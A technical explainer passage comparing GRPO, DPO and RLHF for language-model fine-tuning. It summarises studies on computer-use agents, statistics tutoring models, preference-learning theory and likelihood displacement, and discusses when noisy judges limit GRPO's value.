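GRPO did better in a May 2025 study of agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *ARPO*, trained UI-Tars-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 128 of the 369 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, keeping only tasks that the model had completed at least once in 16 attempts. Their own variant, ARPO, adds experience replay. If every attempt in a group fails, ARPO replaces one with an earlier success so that the scores differ.

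| Training | Success rate on OSWorld |
|---|---|
| None | 23.5% |
| SFT on successful attempts | 21.8% |
| DPO | 22.4% |
| KTO | 24.6% |
| GRPO | 26.0% |
| ARPO | 27.3% |

Every method had the same tasks and number of attempts, but DPO used only one randomly chosen success and one failure per task. GRPO also kept sampling from the improving model. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of scores from that of more or fresher data. With 369 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so GRPO's lead over DPO is suggestive at best. (The paper's main results put ARPO at 29.9%, without explaining the difference.)

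The gains didn't transfer well to tasks outside the training set. In a separate run, training with GRPO on 32 tasks raised success on those tasks from 43.8% to 68.8%, but success on the other 96 fell from 55.2% to 52.1%.

In open-ended chat, Li and colleagues compared GRPO with DivPO, a version of DPO that selects pairs partly for diversity. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.9% to 48.7% with GRPO and 43.5% with DivPO. But GRPO reduced the average number of distinct answers to a prompt from 5.28 to 2.08, while DivPO reduced it to 4.34. If answers become less varied during training, later groups will contain more near-ties, and scoring errors will matter more.

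DPO gave the better model in Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, who adapted Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to statistics. They tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), statistics exam questions and school science questions (ARC):

| Training | GSM8K | AP Statistics | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, version 2 | 58.5% | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| Version 2, then DPO | 57.9% | 40.1% | 40.3% |
| Version 2, then GRPO (three settings) | 54.0–57.2% | 40.1–40.4% | 35.3–39.9% |
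| SFT, version 3.4 | 54.6% | 41.1% | 40.6% |
| Version 3.4, then DPO | 59.0% | 41.5% | 41.8% |

Zeng and Huang conclude that DPO consistently outperformed GRPO. Only version 2 allows a direct comparison, because they never applied GRPO to version 3.4. On version 2, DPO avoided GRPO's losses in mathematics and science but produced almost no gains. On the statistics exam, DPO and the best GRPO setting differ by one question out of 287.

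The data may explain part of GRPO's weak results. Its questions came from two datasets already used in version 2's SFT, while DPO used other preference data. If the model had learned to answer many of those questions reliably, most GRPO groups would have provided little training signal.

### When an explicit reward should help

Theory gives a clearer answer than these experiments, though about a slightly different choice. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with RLHF, which trains a separate reward model first. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the better method depends on what each model is able to represent:

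| Reward model can represent the true reward | Language model can represent the ideal policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Both methods reach the ideal policy |
| yes | no | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| no | yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| no | no | Depends on the case |

RLHF can also have an advantage over DPO when data is limited, because its reward model only has to judge finished outputs. DPO has to teach the language model to estimate, at every token, how good the eventual result is likely to be, which is more complicated to learn.

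Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward of the first token. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's squared error is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. Ignoring constants, the bounds are about 0.03 and 0.1 for 100,000 pairs and 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant. Beyond about a million pairs, the bounds no longer show an advantage for the reward model.

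Their experiments used GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They made a model "weak" by freezing part of it during training. The results matched the middle two rows of the table. With fewer preference pairs, a separate reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

For the tool call, a program that runs the function and compares the result with the right answer gives the true reward without any preference data. This is the most favourable case for an explicit reward. A general reward model that barely distinguishes `"n": 4` from `"n": 5` falls under one of the last two rows. The theory doesn't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation or groups that contain no mistakes.

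### Correct answers can lose probability in GRPO too

Likelihood displacement can also occur without fixed pairs. With a group of two outputs, a GRPO step has the same direction as a DPO step, so the higher-scoring output can lose probability under the same condition.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for likelihood displacement in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight solutions, made one GRPO update, measured how the log-probability of the correct solutions had changed, and reset the model. Some correct solutions barely gained probability and others lost it. The team calls both outcomes "lazy likelihood displacement", a broader term than likelihood displacement.

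Most of these solutions gained far more when the team stopped training against wrong ones. The smallest gains came on questions where the wrong solutions were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. This fits the team's theorem that wrong solutions hold back correct ones more when the two have similar hidden embeddings. The theorem extends Razin and colleagues' analysis of DPO.

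Yet removing the penalty on wrong solutions lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. The team's remedy, NTHR, weakens the penalty only on the tokens where it most limits the likelihood of correct solutions. It raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points across five comparisons. The largest gain came entirely from one test, on which the model solved five more problems, so the benefit is uncertain.

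Displacement was much more damaging in agents that use a search engine. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions over several rounds of search. In the run they examined most closely, correct responses became less likely between steps 60 and 120 while the reward was still rising. Their probability then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. All four models they trained with plain GRPO collapsed within 300 steps.

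One cause they identify is that failed attempts often begin well. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of failed attempts retrieved the same documents as a successful attempt. GRPO gives every token in a failed attempt the same negative advantage, so it penalises these good searches too. If the searches were worded identically, their advantages would cancel across the group. But differently worded searches can retrieve the same documents, and penalising one can then lower the probability of the other.

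To prevent this, Deng and colleagues add a penalty whenever an action in a response with a non-negative advantage loses probability. Training no longer collapsed, and the 7B base model averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering tests, compared with 35.0% for the best GRPO checkpoint from an earlier paper. A very small penalty only delayed the collapse, from about step 200 to step 220. These results support displacement as a cause, though the penalty also limits changes to the model in general, which could itself stabilise training.

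### What a task must offer

Switching to GRPO makes the most sense when the scorer's errors are smaller than the differences between the model's outputs. Suppose the true quality of four translations varies with a standard deviation of 0.011, as in the worked group, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Only about 24% of the variance in the scores then reflects quality. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 scores for each translation raises that share to 83%. Repeated scoring doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

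A developer can check this before training by scoring a few groups several times and comparing how much scores vary between outputs with how much they vary for the same output. A trusted rater should also check some of the rankings, because a judge's scores can be consistent but wrong.

The model must also succeed on some attempts and fail on others, and sampling must not take too much time or computing power. Lu and colleagues ran 256 virtual computers in parallel, and collecting the attempts for one pass through their tasks still took about 1.2 hours.

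GRPO mainly requires accurate scores, and a program can score tool calls exactly when the correct result is known. If the model is already right 97% of the time, the developer can sample more calls per request or concentrate on requests where the model still fails. There may be no judge precise enough to rank translations that differ only slightly in style, and GRPO would then train the model largely on the judge's mistakes.
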